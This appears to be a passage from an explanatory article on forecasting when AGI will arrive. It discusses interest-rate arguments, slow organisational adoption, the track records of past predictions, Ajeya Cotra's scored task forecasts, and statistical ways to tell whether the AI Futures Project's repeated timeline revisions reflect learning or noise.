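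Sceptics have a more sophisticated argument based on interest rates. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish pointed out that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates. A standard formula for the real rate is r = ρ + γg, where ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, while growth of 10% gives a rate of 11%. Chow and colleagues concluded from actual rates that investors didn't expect such growth for decades.

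Interest rates reflect what investors believe, so this argument is only as good as their foresight. Ethan Mollick notes in *The Organizational AI Gap* that only weeks before Claude and Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, betting markets expected one in 2035. Those markets are tiny compared with the government bond market, but they had the advantage of a precise question about capability. Interest rates also depend on whether AI raises growth, which could happen long after AGI arrives.

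### Whether organisations set the pace

Mollick describes companies in which a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times as productive. These numbers are rough because they come from what executives tell him. The companies as a whole haven't sped up as much, because the teams' work is held up by legal, marketing and sales departments that operate as before.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. Their forecast centres on the speed of human and organisational change, which they think will limit how fast that transformation happens. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a reason to study how to speed up trials, not as proof that AI will change little.

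Their view is compatible with an early AGI. A system could be able to do every office job in 2028 and still be doing only a minority of them in 2035. Forecasters who pushed back their dates in 2025 sometimes blurred this distinction between what AI can do and how much it is used. Malcolm Murray, a risk specialist quoted by HotNews.ro, attributed the change partly to AI's uneven performance and partly to real-world inertia. Uneven performance is a reason to expect AGI later, but inertia would mostly delay its effects.

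Slow adoption is also least likely to delay the step that the AI Futures Project cares about, AI companies using their own models for research, because they don't need to persuade a hospital or a regulator first. Kapoor and colleagues make a separate argument about capability. They asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That result predates the autumn's models, and they plan to repeat the test regularly.

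In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three predictions: AI will automate AI research, this will lead to systems far better than people, and those systems will transform the world. Each prediction has a direction, a speed and a scale. Williams thinks good sceptical arguments can still show that the process will be slower and more uneven than its believers expect, but not that they are wrong about its direction.

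He is sceptical, mainly because claims about the fastest change in history need unusually strong evidence. But he knows of no decisive argument against them, so he thinks governments should take them seriously. Even Bouchard expects some later method to produce AGI eventually. Bouchard and Kokotajlo disagree about whether this will take years or decades, and Williams's position is compatible with either.

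### Who has forecast well

People have predicted AGI too early for as long as the field has existed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the 20th century. More recently, forecasters on Metaculus expected a weaker form of general AI by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That month passed, and their median moved to around 2027.

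Bouchard adds narrower forecasts that failed. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said AI would outdo radiologists within five years, but hospitals still employ them. Car companies promised driverless cars long before they could deliver them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and it wasn't. These failures are good reasons to distrust confident short deadlines, but much weaker evidence that the predicted thing won't happen, since driverless cars did arrive and are now safer than human drivers, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

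Forecasts of slow progress have often done badly too. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. One miss proves little, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 cases, but the misses in mathematics have all underestimated progress. Andrej Karpathy reversed his low opinion of coding agents within two months. It is too early to score his separate guess that AGI was a decade away.

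When the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts in late 2025, Marcus took this as confirmation that he had been right. It was never good evidence for that, because it was a change in the group's opinion, not an observation about AI. His argument looks worse now that the group has revised its forecasts again. His own forecast runs to the end of the decade and is still open.

The *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In August 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* graded the scenario as very accurate about coding in early 2026. The scenario wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how much the public would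 care about AI.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this prediction in a form specific enough to be clearly proven wrong, and judged it unlikely to come true.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, set herself one of the fairest tests. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and about 20% for each harder one. In August she scored the results, with a lot of help from two AI models:

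| Field | Task at 80% | Done by August? | Task at 20% | Done by August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | No |
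| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably | Make a game as good as a favourite of hers | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Yes | Write a paper for a leading journal | Arguably |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. But her probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December. By mid-August, AI had done three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, which is only a little ahead of that pace and doesn't mean the forecast failed. The differences between fields are more informative, since mathematics ran well ahead of her forecast while nobody had reported an AI that could plan a wedding from start to finish. Cotra also warns that she picked tasks that are easy to specify, which favours AI.

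### Whether frequent revisions show learning or noise

Here are the median dates that two members of the AI Futures Project gave for an automated coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecast in the first row was itself a big revision. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. METR's report then found this kind of help, so the group's first correction seems to have gone in the wrong direction. Still, the group has been tracking a specific quantity and changing its dates when the evidence changed, which is a sign that it is learning.

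Some revisions rest more on judgement than on data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to new METR measurements. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the shorter horizon takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

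Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters changed their minds too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months, so METR's report should have surprised nobody. He gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance. He also notes that when growth is exponential, a small change in the estimated rate can move a forecast date by years.

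Probability theory offers a way to test his complaint. A good forecast already accounts for every foreseeable change, so the average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities should equal the present one. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate soon should raise it now. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November 2026. This is only weak evidence that it reacts too slowly, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each direction were decided by a coin toss.

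The size of the changes in a forecast can also reveal noise. In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if you start at probability p and update correctly, the squares of your changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time you know the answer. If you start at 50%, the expected total is 0.25. Someone who moves from 50% to 30%, then to 60%, and finally to 100% when the event happens has a total of 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29, which is close to the expected total. Someone who swings between 30% and 70% five times has already reached 0.80, which is far too much for ordinary learning.

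This test requires a series of probabilities for one fixed event, such as an automated coder before 2030, rather than median dates. Lifland's forecast puts 80% of the probability between 2027 and 2070. When a forecast is spread that widely, moving a few percentage points from the 2030s to the 2020s can shift the median by a year or more. A forecaster reported to have "pushed back" AGI by several years may therefore have changed their opinion only slightly.

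The Metaculus forecast for AGI shows that a predicted date can move without forecasters learning much. In December 2024, the median was 2031, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. According to *AGI Timelines* (2026), the median was 2032 or 2033 for most of 2025, then returned to 2031 when several strong models came out in February 2026, with a 25% chance again by 2027. Either the good and bad news of those 14 months cancelled out almost exactly, or the forecasters were mostly reacting to the latest releases.
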